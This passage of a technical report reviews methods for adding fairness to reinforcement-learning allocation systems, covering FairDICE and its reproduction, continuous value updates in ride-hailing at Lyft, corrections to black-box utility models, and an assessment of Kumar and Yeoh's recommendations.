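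Kim and colleagues call the penalty strength β, but this report uses κ because raising it keeps the system closer to its old behaviour, whereas raising a fairness weight usually moves the system away from that behaviour.

The method gives each record a weight and trains a policy to imitate the records with high weights. With the penalty f(x) = ½(x − 1)², the weight is the larger of 1 + e/κ and 0, where e is an estimate of how much better the recorded step was than usual. If e = 0.5, the weight is 1.5 at κ = 1 and 6 at κ = 0.1.

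An example in the paper's appendix shows how this can reduce fairness. One action gives two objectives rewards of 1 and 4, and another gives them 3 and 1. The first action makes up 70% of the data, and both objectives use logarithms.

| Penalty strength κ | Share of first action | Expected returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1.83 and 2.75 |
| 1 | 66% | 1.68 and 2.98 |
| Very large | 70% | 1.60 and 3.10 |

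A stronger penalty moves the policy towards the data and widens the gap between the objectives. The problem is worse if fair decisions never appear in the data. For example, JobAlloc records of one agent holding the job for 100 steps contain no handovers, and FairDICE only reweights recorded steps, so it couldn't learn the fair policy at any κ.

In a small grid world with three goals, FairDICE made returns much more equal with little loss in total return. From 300 random trajectories, it learned a policy with a total return of 0.082, compared with 0.086 for a version that ignored fairness. It scored 0.996 on Jain's index, which equals 1 when all returns are the same, while the other version scored 0.500. However, the random trajectories covered all three goals far better than a utility-only system's logs would.

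Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, reproduced the grid-world findings with code from Kim and colleagues. They then made the data unequal, with 80% of goal visits to one goal and 10% to each of the others. FairDICE was still fairer than the version that ignored fairness, but its Jain score peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 on balanced data.

The FairDICE test closest to Matthew had 100 individuals in five groups, and groups that had received more got better options later. FairDICE came close to a fair policy when it learned from random decisions but failed when it learned from biased ones. An operator who adds fairness to a utility-only system will usually have data from biased decisions.

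Adema and colleagues also found that a programming error had cancelled the record weights in all the published robot experiments, so the method had only imitated the data, as Kim and colleagues confirmed. With the error fixed, most values of κ did worse than plain imitation, although the method clearly beat imitation on one dataset. No rule for choosing κ worked across tasks. An operator may therefore need trial runs to choose it, which is a serious drawback because the method is meant to avoid them.

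### Updating values during operation

Ride-hailing companies routinely use value models that keep learning. *Value Function is All You Need* (Tang et al., 2021) proposed a value function that learns continuously from current trips and periodically blends in a model trained on historical data. In simulation, this method beat the winners of both tracks of a 2020 ride-hailing competition.

Lyft introduced continuous updates across its markets in 2021. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a value V(s) for a driver's place and time. After a trip or a short wait, the system updates it by

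V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)],

where r is the fare, d is the duration, s′ is the driver's next state and α sets the size of the update. The system learns from the trips that its current matching policy produces. Earlier systems could leave their values unchanged for a week or so.

This approach reduces continuation error and, over time, coverage error, but it can be slow. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and each update spans one time unit. If a state and its successor are overvalued by the same amount, one update removes only 1% of the state's error, and halving it takes 69 updates. If the successor's value is already correct, each update removes 10%, and halving the error takes seven updates.

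Azagirre and colleagues tested the system for a month by switching it on and off. The system reduced the number of requests for which Lyft found no driver by 13% and rider cancellations by 3%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. But they compared the system with matching that used no learned values, so the gains don't show how much continuous updates improve on a fixed value model. The test also didn't include a fairness weight.

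Lyft's project took substantial engineering work, lasting from early 2020 to late 2021. An early version often recommended poor matches because it left out details of the market. Lyft chose a simple, transparent model over a neural network. Testing was slow because most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch.

Blending in an older model can bring errors back. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) notes that an earlier online scheme relied on periodic resets to a model trained offline, and presents a version without them. If the offline model predates the fairness weight, each reset would restore some of its continuation error. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes periodic retraining. Retraining is easier to manage, but the values remain out of date between rounds.

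Updating the model during operation suits ride-hailing because fares arrive within minutes. In homelessness services, it can take months to learn whether a household has returned to homelessness, and poor decisions affect people in the meantime.

### Options when the utility model can't be retrained

If agents' rewards are observable, an operator can train a small network D to predict the error in a black-box utility model U. The corrected estimate is U + D, and training moves D towards

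r_u + γ[U(next) + D(next)] − U(now),

where the next allocation is the one the deployed policy chooses. Suppose U predicts 7 now and 5 for the next allocation, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. If D starts at 0, its first target is 1 + 4.5 − 7 = −1.5.

This is the split method with the old model as a starting point, so it can treat both errors. It may learn faster than a new model if the old one is mostly right. The operator can also remove D at β = 0 and recover the old system exactly. However, this repair requires training a new network and querying the black box many times, and a change to the vendor's model could suddenly make the correction wrong.

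Capping β requires no training. The operator raises β only while the errors measured in tests remain acceptable. The cap reduces both errors by keeping more of the old decisions, but it rules out fairer policies that need a higher β.

Capping the fairness weight may sacrifice less fairness than it seems, because variance began to fall before utility did in Kumar and Yeoh's experiments. But the fixed-utility method switches sharply from almost no handovers to many, so an operator may find few settings that produce a moderate number.

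Raising β gradually helps most when the utility model is still learning. Suppose a full increase would create an error of 5, and each update removes 1% of the remaining error. Ten equal increases with 100 updates between them would keep the error below 0.8. With a fixed model, a gradual increase gives the operator time to notice problems and F time to adapt. But once the system settles into the same pattern, the utility error at the final β is the same as it would be after a single increase.

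### How well the evidence supports Kumar and Yeoh's advice

Kumar and Yeoh recommend the split method where possible, the fixed-utility method for a black box, and the joint method when the operator already knows the desired trade-off.

There is a good case for the split method because it clearly led in the Matthew environment and three models covered a wide range of trade-offs. Results in the other environments were mixed, so they don't show that it always performs better.

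The advice on the joint method is also reasonable, since it performs about as well with one fewer network. But Kumar and Yeoh don't report training times for each method separately, so we don't know how much time it saves.

They call the fixed-utility method "the optimal choice" for a black box, which goes beyond their evidence because they didn't compare it with a learned correction. A vendor's model might also fit the task less well than the network they froze.

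A black box doesn't rule out the split method either, as long as the operator can observe rewards and run trials. The advice is most convincing when utilities are people's stated preferences and there are no later rewards to learn from. If those preferences are only about the immediate allocation, they also can't contain continuation error.
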